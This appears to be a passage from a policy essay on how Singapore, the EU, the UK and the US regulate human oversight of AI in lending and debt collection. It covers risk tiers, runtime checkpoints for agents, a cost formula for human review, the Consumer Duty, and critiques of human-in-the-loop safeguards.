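The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), which represents about 150 firms, including banks and asset managers, supported a risk-based approach. Many of its objections were that the draft applied this approach inconsistently. It said the scope was so broad that banks might need full governance for low-impact internal tools, such as those that detect anomalies in data. It also argued that a complete inventory entry for every use of AI would be an immense burden, and that low-risk uses should need only a few details.

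This is the argument for tiers applied to the compliance department, whose time is also limited. It is a strong argument, since a risk officer documenting a tool that summarises research papers is not examining the collections system. However, a bank decides how much to write about a tool from its first impression of the risk, so the care worker's message sorter might well have received the short entry. A short entry would do little harm if it at least included which customers the tool affects and what happens to them when it makes a mistake.

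ASIFMA also objected to complexity as a main dimension of risk. Most of its members thought complexity did not reliably match real-world outcomes, because a simple model can seriously affect clients while a complicated internal tool may matter little. They added that if MAS classed all AI agents as complex, the category would not distinguish between them. ASIFMA wanted the rating to depend mainly on impact and reliance, with complexity as a secondary factor. The criticism is fair when complexity is used to measure harm. A three-line rule that refuses forbearance to anyone with two missed payments could hurt more people than a complex language model that drafts internal memos.

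Much of the letter concerned AI that banks obtain from other companies. ASIFMA argued that a bank should not have to control a system throughout its life if the system runs entirely in a supplier's environment and the bank did not buy, configure or manage it as AI. It also wanted suppliers to remain accountable for the parts they control. The complaint about feasibility is fair, because a bank cannot inspect what a supplier refuses to reveal. But a borrower who receives threatening messages from an AI collections agent bought from a supplier has a contract with the lender and usually not with the supplier. If the lender could pass responsibility to the supplier, the borrower might have nobody to hold to account.

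The association also questioned "kill switches". It said immediate shutdown might not be feasible for some systems, and asked when a bank could use milder measures, such as limiting how fast a system acts, disabling one function or rerouting cases. In collections, these measures may sometimes be better for customers. If a lender switched off an agent handling 5,000 conversations, borrowers could be left unsure whether their new payment plans had taken effect. Disabling only the agent's ability to send demands would stop the harm from those demands and let borrowers finish their conversations.

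### What changed in the final Guidelines

The final Guidelines take effect in two stages. Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, as Tan reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the earlier date applies to oversight by the firm's leadership and to systems for managing AI risk. The later date applies to controls over the AI life cycle and to the firm's capability in staff and technology. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) gives only the 2027 date, though it mentions that firms may proceed in phases, while other accounts include a date in 2028.

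The draft proposed a single 12-month transition. ASIFMA's members did not object to this if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but the association also suggested a longer or phased timetable for the more complex areas. The final version gives firms the extra time. The draft treated human oversight of individual systems as a life cycle control, so that expectation probably belongs to the 2028 phase. A Singaporean bank may therefore have to identify its high-risk systems a year before it has to show that people oversee them properly.

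MAS conceded less on scope. The Guidelines still cover all institutions and all forms of AI, although firms apply them in proportion to their risks. MAS also kept firms responsible for managing the risks of third-party AI. This was one of several life cycle controls in the draft, and MAS's announcement of the final version listed it as one of four key expectations. The Guidelines may soon need a supplement on agents, as Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

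### Checking an agent before each action

A rating describes a system in general, but an agent chooses its own steps, so the same agent might send a harmless reminder and then change the terms of a loan. The white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) proposes controlling each action separately. MAS published it on 3 July 2026 with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. The paper is an industry proposal that firms do not have to adopt.

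SAFR is for agents that can act on their own, including those that approve credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore. It puts a governance checkpoint after each decision an agent makes and before the decision takes effect, as the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia explains in *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The checkpoint verifies the agent's identity and permissions, and whether the proposed action is within the firm's risk limits. If the action meets a trigger for human review, a person reviews it before it takes effect. The system also records what happened at each decision so that the firm can later reconstruct why an action went ahead.

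A lender might allow its collections agent to move a payment date by up to 14 days and to freeze interest for one month. If a borrower asked for a ten-day delay, the checkpoint would let the agent grant it. If the agent proposed to freeze interest for three months, the checkpoint would hold the change until an adviser had looked at it. This is review by exception, in which the firm sets the referral threshold and software outside the agent enforces it.

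Where the check happens matters because, as Mills observed, a genuine agent chooses when to ask for human input. An agent that misunderstands a case may also fail to see that it needs help. Under SAFR, the firm's rules determine when human input is required, so an overconfident agent cannot approve its own three-month freeze. Checks at this point also suit agents' speed. Rajah & Tann Asia note that agents increasingly act faster than people can practically intervene, so an employee who only monitors their actions has little chance of stopping a bad one.

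Limits of this kind are easiest to write for payments and trades, which have an amount, a recipient and an account. Hardship is harder to put into a rule. A checkpoint that checked the care worker's reminders one at a time would have passed them all. Her lender could limit the number of reminders sent after a customer replies, but only if it foresaw that kind of harm. If it made the triggers very sensitive instead, advisers would have to review a queue of mostly harmless actions, and would again be short of the time that tiers are supposed to save for riskier ones.

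### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) ties risk to a system's purpose and sets the main risk categories by law. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The preamble's reasons are that these systems determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and that they may repeat historical patterns of discrimination. Because the category covers only natural persons, it excludes models that assess limited companies but may include those that assess sole traders.

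Developers can take a system on the list out of the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. The Court of Justice treated credit scoring as profiling in the *SCHUFA* case, so a lender would struggle to claim this exemption by arguing that its score only prepares for an underwriter's decision.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

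- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

A separate article requires the lender to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Lenders that use AI to assess creditworthiness must also consider its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

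It is fairly clear that Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each loan decision, because the Act requires human confirmation for another high-risk use but has no similar rule for credit. It generally forbids acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A lender might satisfy Article 14 while refusing loans automatically if a team studies the results and can stop the system, although the lender would still need a valid exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

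How this applies to agents is less settled. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium discussion site, argues that firms should have to show effective oversight for each action an agent takes, because an agent that passed every test before launch can still cause loss "through a sequence of individually innocuous actions". This is one contributor's reading, and Article 14 itself refers to the system and its output. The post's reasoning also supports having someone review the whole sequence, since checks on single actions could miss this kind of loss.

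Debt collection and complaints handling do not appear on the high-risk list by name. A collections system that predicts what a borrower can repay might count as evaluating creditworthiness, particularly if the lender uses the result to grant a new loan or restructure an old one. Software that only chooses the time and wording of reminders would be harder to classify this way. The list includes some AI that helps courts, or bodies that settle disputes out of court, to apply the law to the facts. That could cover an ombudsman's system, but a lender that investigates complaints against itself is not such a body.

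Other parts of the Act still apply to these activities. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if it materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An AI collections agent that learned to frighten people in severe debt into borrowing elsewhere could break this rule. A company must also make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Neither rule would have helped the care worker much if she had lived in Germany. Her lender's scoring model would have been classed as high-risk, but the software that misread her message, which did her more harm, probably would not have been.

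The high-risk duties do not yet apply to credit. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Most of the duties will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting most of them.

One advantage of the fixed list over Singapore's method is that a lender cannot escape the category by deciding that its credit model is unimportant. Firms that rate their own systems have a reason to rate them low, and British firms have been able to do so where a system affected only a few customers. But the list treats a £200 overdraft and a £300,000 mortgage alike, and it leaves out harmful uses that legislators did not think of, while Singapore's approach can cover an AI collections agent as soon as a bank recognises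 the risk.

### When a review is worth its cost

Both approaches leave a lender to decide which individual cases a person should see, and a short calculation can help. Let p be the chance that the system makes a mistake in a case, q the chance that the result is still wrong after a person has reviewed it, H the harm in pounds from a mistake, and c the cost of the review.

If the lender lets the system decide, the expected harm is p × H. If it sends the case to a person, the expected harm falls to q × H, but the lender also pays c. Review is worthwhile when the first amount is larger than the second amount plus the cost, which gives the rule:

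**(p − q) × H > c**

The left-hand side is the harm that a review is expected to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that the system is wrong in 4% of cases, the result after review is wrong in 3%, and a review costs £15. Each review then reduces the chance of a mistake by one percentage point.

| Mistake | Harm (H) | Harm a review prevents, on average | Result at £15 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
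| Wrongly refusing a one-month payment pause to a customer with savings | £300 | £3 | Automate |
| The same refusal to a customer with no reserves | £1,500 | £15 | Break-even |
| Wrongful repossession | £20,000 | £200 | Review |

The first two rows show the same mistake by the same system and differ only in the customer's savings. The formula takes that difference into account, but a tier based only on the type of decision would not. To use the formula this way, the lender has to know which customers have no savings, and firms often get that wrong.

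The result is very sensitive to the quality of the review. With these figures, a review breaks even at £1,500 of harm. If better training and more time reduced q to 2%, it would break even at £750, and more cases would justify a review. If q rose to 3.5%, it would break even at £3,000. Once q equals p, review is never worth its cost, however great the harm, because it leaves the risk unchanged. If q is higher than p, reviewers introduce more errors than they remove, and they do the most damage when they review the most serious cases.

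C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) sets out an earlier version of this rule for machines that recognise printed characters. The machine can either name a character or reject it, leaving it for some other treatment. The best policy is to reject a character when the chance of misreading it exceeds a threshold. If correct answers carry no penalty, the threshold is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. The referral formula gives the same rule when reviewers never make mistakes, because setting q to zero leaves p × H > c, or p > c/H.

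Leaving out q, which amounts to assuming a perfect reviewer, would lower the break-even harm in the example to £375, a quarter of the real figure. A lender that used Chow's rule without measuring how well its own reviewers perform would send them many cases where review does too little good to justify its cost.

Chow's rule also shows why an average error rate is a poor guide to which cases to refer. Suppose that, of 1,000 requests for a payment pause, 900 are clear and the system gets 1% of them wrong. The other 100 are unclear, and it gets 31% of those wrong. That makes 40 mistakes, so the average error rate is still 4%. If each mistake costs £300, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only £3 of harm per clear case. For the unclear cases, a reviewer who was still wrong 20% of the time would prevent £33 of harm per case, more than twice the cost of the review. A lender can therefore have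 good reason to refer some low-stakes cases, if the system can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong.

The lender refers the most doubtful cases to a person first, so each further group it refers contains fewer mistakes. At some point the lender would do more good by spending the money on improving the system, or on giving reviewers more time for each case, than by referring more cases.

### What the formula leaves out

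The formula leaves out the value of being heard, so under it the lender has no duty to give the borrower a hearing when q equals p. The lender could add a sum for dignity. At £5 a hearing, the break-even harm would fall from £1,500 to £1,000, and at £15 or more every case would go to a person. But the calculation can't determine what the sum should be, and someone who thinks a hearing matters in itself would object to setting a price at all. On that view, a lender may use tiers to choose which cases it reviews without a request, but it may not take away a customer's right to ask for a review.

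The lender also has to know p, and small uncertainties matter because the formula depends on the difference between two small numbers. If a lender checks 1,000 decisions and finds 40 mistakes, the true error rate could easily be 3% or 5%. A review that leaves an error rate of 3% is worthless if the true rate is already 3%, but if the true rate is 5%, the review pays for itself once each mistake causes at least £750 of harm. The estimate may also become inaccurate when the lender changes the model or a recession brings in borrowers unlike those in the sample.

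Complexity therefore matters more than ASIFMA allowed, because a lender may know less about when a complicated system fails, even if the system is not necessarily more harmful. That uncertainty can justify more testing, and more human review while the lender gathers evidence. An adviser who finds that the system has misread "off sick" also learns that it may have misread every other borrower who used the phrase. The formula includes only the benefit to the case under review, so it understates the value of early reviews that expose a common fault.

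Unreported harm causes a more serious error, because it makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose a lender measures mistakes by counting complaints, and only one in four affected customers complains. The system's measured error rate would be 1% instead of 4%, and the rate after review would be 0.75% instead of 3%. The apparent benefit of a review would shrink to a quarter of a percentage point, and the break-even harm would rise from £1,500 to £6,000. A customer with no reserves would then appear well inside the range for automation. The customers least able to complain would lose their reviews because the harm to them was not counted. To avoid this, a lender has to look for mistakes itself, for example by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer.

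The formula also adds together costs borne by different people. The lender pays for the review, but the borrower suffers most of the harm. If a wrongful repossession costs the borrower £20,000 and the lender expects to lose only £1,200 in compensation and legal fees, a review saves the lender £12 on average and costs it £15. A lender that counted only its own losses would automate the repossession decision, even though review would prevent an average of £200 of harm to the borrower.

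## Position three: no fixed limit, but the firm answers for the outcome

A lender that counts only its own losses may automate a decision that could cost a borrower far more. Legislators could require people to review such decisions, but supporters of outcome accountability would rather hold the lender responsible for what happens to the borrower and let it decide where people are needed. They argue that if a wrongful repossession hurts the lender as well as the borrower, the lender will pay for a review without being required to.

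Part of their case is that the technology is changing quickly. Mills reports that developers released more than 20 frontier models, the most capable of their time, between late 2025 and July 2026. Mills also cites measurements by the research group METR of the longest software task that leading models could finish unaided about half the time. In March 2024 that task would have taken a person roughly four minutes, and by February 2026 it would have taken 12 hours. A lender would want a much higher success rate, but an autonomy limit drafted in early 2024 would have been designed for much weaker systems than lenders can buy now.

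Firms also know their own customers better than rule-makers do. Suppose two lenders use the same AI collections agent. One finances cars for salaried professionals, and the other makes small loans to people whose working hours change every week. A single limit strict enough for the second lender's customers would waste staff time at the first, and each lender can see from its own accounts which kind of customer it has.

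A firm can also comply with a limit on autonomy without protecting anyone. If an employee must approve every repayment plan, a lender can hire someone to approve them all without checking. That approval is no defence if the lender has to show that borrowers could afford the plans. The lender is responsible whether or not its system is classed as high-risk. Most lists of high-risk systems leave out the kind of software that misread the care worker's text message, but her lender would still have to answer for the month of reminders that followed.

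### What the Consumer Duty asks of an automated decision

The UK has gone furthest with this approach. The FCA told MPs in late 2025 that it did not want prescriptive rules for AI and would rely on existing regimes, according to the law firm BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). The main ones are the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime, which makes named individuals responsible for what their firm does. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, likewise says that the FCA has made no new AI rules and that the existing ones apply.

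*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises what the Duty requires. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, tell customers what they need to know, and help them work towards their financial goals. These requirements apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The care worker's lender would have trouble with all of it. It could not have known that she would fall ill, but any lender can foresee that some borrowers in arrears are ill and will mention it in ordinary words. If the reminders gave the amount due but didn't say she could ask for lower payments, she lacked the information she most needed. She got support only after she missed a second payment and telephoned. The law firm Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* warns of this kind of failure, in which automation removes the more nuanced help that customer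 support staff can give, and describes it as a particular risk for vulnerable customers.

To comply, a lender has to decide what a good outcome is before it switches the system on. *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, by the consultancy Grant Thornton, advises firms to map the customer's journey, including the parts AI handles, and define a good outcome for it. For the message sorter, the lender might decide that a borrower who reports a change in circumstances should hear from an adviser within two working days, and could then check how often that happened. The care worker's text would have counted as a success if the lender had instead measured the share of borrowers who reply to a reminder.

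The lender must also have records to support its account. Mills points out that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and that language models can give different answers to similar questions. Models can also become less reliable as products and customers' behaviour change. If a supplier replaces the model in May, a lender that kept no record of the earlier version may be unable to explain how that version sorted a message in March. The Duty therefore limits autonomy indirectly, because a firm takes a risk when it lets a system act in ways the firm cannot later reconstruct.

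### A named manager who must take reasonable steps

A company can treat compensation as a running cost, but a director whose own career is at stake is less likely to do so, which is why the regime holds individuals responsible. The test is whether a senior manager took reasonable steps, so a bad outcome for a customer does not by itself show that the manager failed.

For the head of collections at the care worker's lender, reasonable steps might include testing the sorter on messages from borrowers who were ill, and asking each month how many of those borrowers had reached an adviser. A manager who approved the purchase after a demonstration by the supplier, and never asked about it again, would have little evidence of having taken such steps. Albu reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build a system or buy it, so blaming the supplier would not help.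 This rules out the division of responsibility with suppliers that ASIFMA wanted in Singapore, although a lender may still recover money from its supplier.

It is less clear which manager should be responsible. According to the law firm Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA has consulted on whether firms should give one senior manager a specific responsibility for AI, add it to the existing responsibilities of several, or only receive guidance on what reasonable steps mean for AI. A single AI manager would be easy to identify and might understand the technology, but the head of collections could then regard a misread message as somebody else's mistake. Leaving the responsibility with the head of collections keeps it close to the borrowers, but that person may know little about how the model fails.

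No firm that contributed to the Mills Review argued for changing the accountability model, though many were considering how to keep complying with it as they automate more. Mills agreed that the regime still applies and left firms and regulators to work out how it applies. Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, thought it would become harder to say who is responsible as AI begins to act on people's behalf. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime to stay as they are, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

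### Where Mills expects firms to put people

Mills forecasts that firms will automate routine, reversible tasks first and control high-value or material ones more tightly. This implies that firms will create risk tiers without being required to. The result looks much like the second position, except that the firm sets the tiers and answers for them if they are wrong.

Mills adds another factor, the strength of the firm's governance. A lender that monitors its system daily might therefore reasonably give it more autonomy on the same task than a lender that relies on a quarterly report. A fixed limit could not take that difference into account. But each lender judges its own governance, and the lender with weaker monitoring may be more confident in its own.

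Mills does not accept the presence of an employee as proof of control. Reviewers can be overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on what the model produces. It will "not be enough to say that a person remains 'in the loop'", and a firm will have to be clear about several things. For an adviser who approves repayment plans that an agent has drafted, they might work out as follows:

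- what the adviser is there to do, such as checking that the borrower can afford the plan, and not merely that the form is complete;
- what information the adviser receives, which should include the borrower's own messages as well as the agent's summary;
- when the adviser can intervene, ideally before the borrower has seen the plan;
- how the firm records a disagreement, so that a manager can see whether advisers ever reject a plan;
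- how a case moves on to a specialist, for instance when a borrower mentions a suicidal thought.

These requirements are close to the definition of meaningful human involvement in data protection law. Under that law, a decision may fall under Article 22 if the employee involved doesn't meet them. In the British scheme, a firm would offer them as part of its evidence if a supervisor asked why things went wrong.

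Mills doubted in the foreword that full autonomy would suit the present rules or be acceptable to the British public, but the review proposes no ban. The framework becomes harder to apply once a person only observes, because no person makes each decision, and consent, accountability, audit and redress become harder to arrange. A senior manager could still set the boundaries and watch the results, but would find it harder to tell a particular borrower who had decided to pursue her.

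The evidence on public appetite comes from a survey of 5,026 UK adults by Yonder Consulting for the review. Some 36% would definitely or probably use AI that looked at their finances and made recommendations. This fell to 30% for AI that could act but asked permission each time, and to 20% for AI that acted alone on preset instructions or goals. Mills also treats the 20% as a sign of demand, which is fair for a technology that few people had tried. But respondents were thinking of tools that would work for them, and being willing to let an agent move their savings does not mean they agree to let a lender's agent chase them for a debt.

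### The FCA's guidance of October and November 2026

Firms had welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but found it hard to tell how existing rules applied to new situations, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The regulator drew these from its contact with industry, its supervision of firms and its AI Lab, which helps firms test new systems.

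The guidance covers three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA thus deals with vulnerable customers under the general duty to deliver good outcomes and sets no separate limit on AI autonomy for them. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, said the guidance highlighted the importance of controls, particularly where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. On that reading, a firm needs controls on a score that an underwriter usually follows as much as on a system that refuses applicants by itself.

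The examples are not rules, but firms may soon find it risky to ignore them. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies and that lawyers warn enforcement may follow. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans to test how firms use AI and is adding six of the Mills Review's seven recommendations to existing work.

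In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK had already asked for clarity about existing rules, while some of its members warned that examples must not become prescriptive requirements. The worry is realistic. Suppose a regulator praised a lender for having an adviser phone every borrower who mentions illness. Compliance officers at other firms would copy the practice, even where a text message suited their customers better, because they would then have less to explain. Examples could therefore become the fixed limits that the regulator had declined to set, though they are still easier to replace than legislation when they go out of date.

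The second publication, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November and concerns systems that act. Albu reports that firms should be able to show they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks in real time and in stress situations. The FCA doesn't set a maximum level of autonomy.

The mention of stress matters for any firm that passes difficult cases to staff, because a test in a normal month would not show whether it has enough staff for a recession. Suppose an AI collections agent handles 20,000 conversations a week and refers 5% of them, or 1,000, to advisers who can handle 1,200. If a recession doubles the number of conversations and one in ten borrowers needs an adviser, there will be 4,000 referrals a week. The lender must then let people wait, hire quickly or raise the referral threshold so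 that the agent keeps more of the hard cases.

The FCA also told firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A firm has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. For example, a borrower's agent might accept a repayment plan of £200 a month from the lender's agent when the borrower had meant to pay no more than £120. If the lender never checked the agent's authority, the borrower could end up with a plan she cannot afford even though both agents worked as designed.

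This accountability covers only firms that the FCA regulates. Around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and Mills found that few people realise formal routes to redress will not apply. If a borrower follows a chatbot's bad advice about her arrears, there may therefore be no firm that has to answer for the outcome. The FCA says that a business whose AI agent gives financial advice or arranges credit still needs authorisation if it is called a technology provider, but Parliament sets the boundary of regulation. According to A&O Shearman, the FCA will review that boundary within three to six months of the Mills Review.

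### The American duty to give reasons

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, whatever tool it used to decide. The lender may let software make every refusal on its own, but it cannot use the software's complexity to excuse a vague explanation.

In effect, this limits how opaque a system may be, but not how autonomous. If a lender cannot extract specific reasons from a model, it cannot properly use that model to refuse people, even if an underwriter signs each refusal letter. The applicant gets something definite to check, much as CK did in the Austrian case, and does not have to prove that the outcome was bad.

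But a lender can give an accurate, specific reason for an unfair decision, and a duty to explain does not by itself ensure that a person will reconsider it. A duty that begins when a lender refuses credit would also not have covered the care worker's reminders. The Consumer Duty is much broader, but it is harder for a firm to know when it has done enough to comply.

### The Treasury Committee asks for guidance

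That uncertainty concerned the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that examines financial regulators. In its report on AI in financial services at the start of 2026, the committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance for firms by the end of the year, according to LawFuel. The FCA then promised further guidance, and published its examples more than two months before the deadline.

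The committee's demand exposes a weakness in the case for outcome accountability. In theory, a firm will put people where they are needed because it bears the consequences of getting this wrong. But it cannot work out those consequences if it cannot tell what the regulator will count as a good outcome. Under the same rules, a cautious lender may then keep advisers on routine date changes that software could handle, while a bolder one automates hardship requests and waits to see whether anyone objects.

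Firms wanted this clarity too. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and reported that respondents asked for help interpreting the existing regime, not for a new one. The MPs and the industry may still disagree about whether the October publication is enough, since a collection of examples can be practical without being comprehensive. A lender whose case resembles none of the examples still has only the Duty's general wording to go on.

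### What a firm can know before it acts

Holding firms responsible for foreseeable harm gives them a reason to look for it. They can find less of it before launch when the affected customers are rare.

Suppose a lender tests its message sorter on 2,000 replies before using it fully. One reply in a hundred mentions illness indirectly, as the care worker's did, so the trial contains 20 of them. If the sorter misclassifies six of the 20, it fails nearly a third of these borrowers, but those mistakes add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate, so a manager who looks only at that rate could miss the problem.

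Even if the sorter reads all 20 correctly, its true error rate for such messages could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that ceiling to 1% would take about 300 such messages read without a mistake. Because only one reply in a hundred is of this kind, the lender would need to collect some 30,000 replies. It could gather the messages faster by finding old ones from borrowers who later turned out to be ill, or by asking advisers to write realistic ones, but only if it already suspected the problem.

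Supervised trials can help with this, because a regulator who has watched several lenders make the same mistake can tell the next one what to look for. In December 2025, the uses that firms were testing with the FCA included complaints handling and support for resolving debts, according to PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI*.

Many firms do not seem to act on the risks they recognise. In a survey reported in Financial Reporter's *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers*, 40% of organisations identified digital exclusion as a major risk for vulnerable customers, but only 24% assessed it when they introduced AI. Reduced access to human support concerned 41%, but only 29% built in a way for customers to reach a person. Some may have had a good reason not to, for example because their AI never deals with customers. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile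 with the prediction that accountable firms will put people where they are needed.

Even a diligent firm can miss harm that only shows up across several firms. Suppose six lenders buy the same affordability model, and it undervalues income from agency work. Each lender sees a few refused applicants and a healthy loan book, while an agency nurse is refused by all six. Making each lender answer for its own outcomes would not solve this, because no lender's outcomes look bad. Mills warned that relying on similar models and data could make firms behave alike, and recommended that the FCA build its own AI-enabled supervision to find patterns across firms.

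### What a customer gains after the harm

Accountability can help customers by compensating them for a lender's mistakes and by giving the lender a financial reason to prevent them. Prevention is more valuable because compensation cannot undo some harms, such as a former partner learning of a customer's arrears from a lender's message. How much accountability does to prevent mistakes depends on how often lenders that cause harm actually have to pay.

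A version of the referral formula from the second position shows this. Let d be the share of mistakes for which the lender pays, and L the amount it pays each time. A lender that considers only its own costs will review a case when (p − q) × d × L > c. With the earlier figures, where a review costs £15 and lowers the chance of a mistake by one percentage point, d × L must exceed £1,500 for the lender to review the case.

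If a wrongful repossession costs the borrower £20,000 and the lender pays full compensation in one case in four, each mistake costs the lender £5,000 on average, and it will pay for the review. A borrower with no savings might lose £3,000 because the system wrongly refused her a payment pause. In cases like hers, a review costs £15 and prevents £30 of harm on average. But if only one such borrower in four obtains compensation, the lender expects to pay £750 per mistake. A review then saves it only £7.50, so it will automate the decision. It would pay for the review if it had to compensate more than half of these borrowers, or if it had to pay several times the loss whenever a borrower's claim succeeded.

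Vulnerable customers are less likely to complain, so d is lowest for them. If lenders only have to pay compensation, they therefore have the least reason to protect the people a mistake hurts most. The British regime tries to correct this by expecting firms to test outcomes without waiting for complaints, and by making a senior manager answer for the result. A fine or damage to that manager's career can outweigh the many small payments the lender avoids when customers don't complain.

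However, judging lenders by outcomes gives them a reason not to look for harm. A lender that searches its records for borrowers it mistreated will find more of them, and owe them more, than a lender that doesn't look. Lenders gain from searching only if supervisors treat a failure to look as seriously as the harm itself.

The records may also mislead a lender that does search. Once the sorter had labelled the care worker's text a promise to pay, her next missed payment would appear in the data as a broken promise. A monthly report built on those labels would show an unreliable borrower and a system working normally. In an example Mills gives of the highest level of autonomy, AI monitors customer outcomes and chooses how to respond, while a committee oversees the results. If that AI relied on the same labels, the committee would see nothing wrong until somebody read the borrower's text.

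## Position four: human review is a weak safeguard

An employee who read the care worker's text could have helped her only if they had been ready to disagree with the label software had already given it. The other three positions all rely on such a reviewer at some point, but sceptics doubt that reviewers catch many of a system's mistakes. Some also argue that relying on human review makes it easier to use bad systems.

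### Green's two objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. The survey concerned public bodies, but it included the GDPR, which also binds lenders, and Green thought much of the analysis applied outside government.

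Green cites evidence of two opposite failings in human review. The first is automation bias, in which reviewers rely too heavily on software. An adviser may overlook a borrower's illness because the software raised no alert (an error of omission), or an underwriter may follow a low score and refuse an applicant whose bank statements show that she can afford the loan (an error of commission). The second failing is rejecting good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The two failings do not cancel out, because the same reviewer can accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

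Some of this evidence comes from experiments that Green and Chen published between 2019 and 2021. Green reports that participants struggled to judge how accurate a prediction was, usually departed from it in the wrong cases, and used it in racially biased ways. These experiments predate systems that can write a fluent justification for every recommendation, but Green's review already included studies in which an explanation made people trust a wrong answer more.

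Green disputes that the usual conditions for meaningful involvement prevent such failures. Reviewers with the authority to override a system tend to use that authority badly. Explanations do not reliably help them find mistakes. Telling them to weigh all the evidence has limited effect, since automation bias persists even after training and instructions to verify the system's answer.

Green traces the problem to one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. A firm installs a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. This reasoning is persuasive when the reviewer and the system use the same data. But an underwriter can know that one applicant's salary arrived late because she had changed jobs, even if the scorecard predicts better across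 all applicants.

Green also objects that human oversight excuses flawed systems. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time. A lender could likewise advertise its model's accuracy and, when the model fails, blame the underwriter who signed the letter.

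The British senior managers regime partly answers this second objection, because the head of collections remains responsible for the system as well as for the advisers. The temptation remains, though, because a manager under investigation could present a team of reviewers as a reasonable step even if the team had never stopped anything.

### Automate and audit, or leave the decision to people

If reviewers add little, a lender could let the system decide and have staff audit the results instead. Suppose four employees each approve 250 repayment plans a day and almost never object. The lender could drop the approvals and have each employee examine 25 completed cases a day thoroughly. If a fault affected 2% of plans, the employees could expect to see it in two of their 100 cases each day, and could then have it corrected for everyone. Until then, about 20 borrowers a day would receive a faulty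 plan, so this approach suits only plans that the lender can quickly put right.

The same doubts can support the opposite conclusion. If a decision is safe to automate only when a person catches the mistakes, and people don't catch them, a lender should not automate it. Green argues that an algorithm needing frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn. But people also decide badly on their own. *Rise of the Machines* reports that algorithmic underwriting of car loans outperformed the human process.

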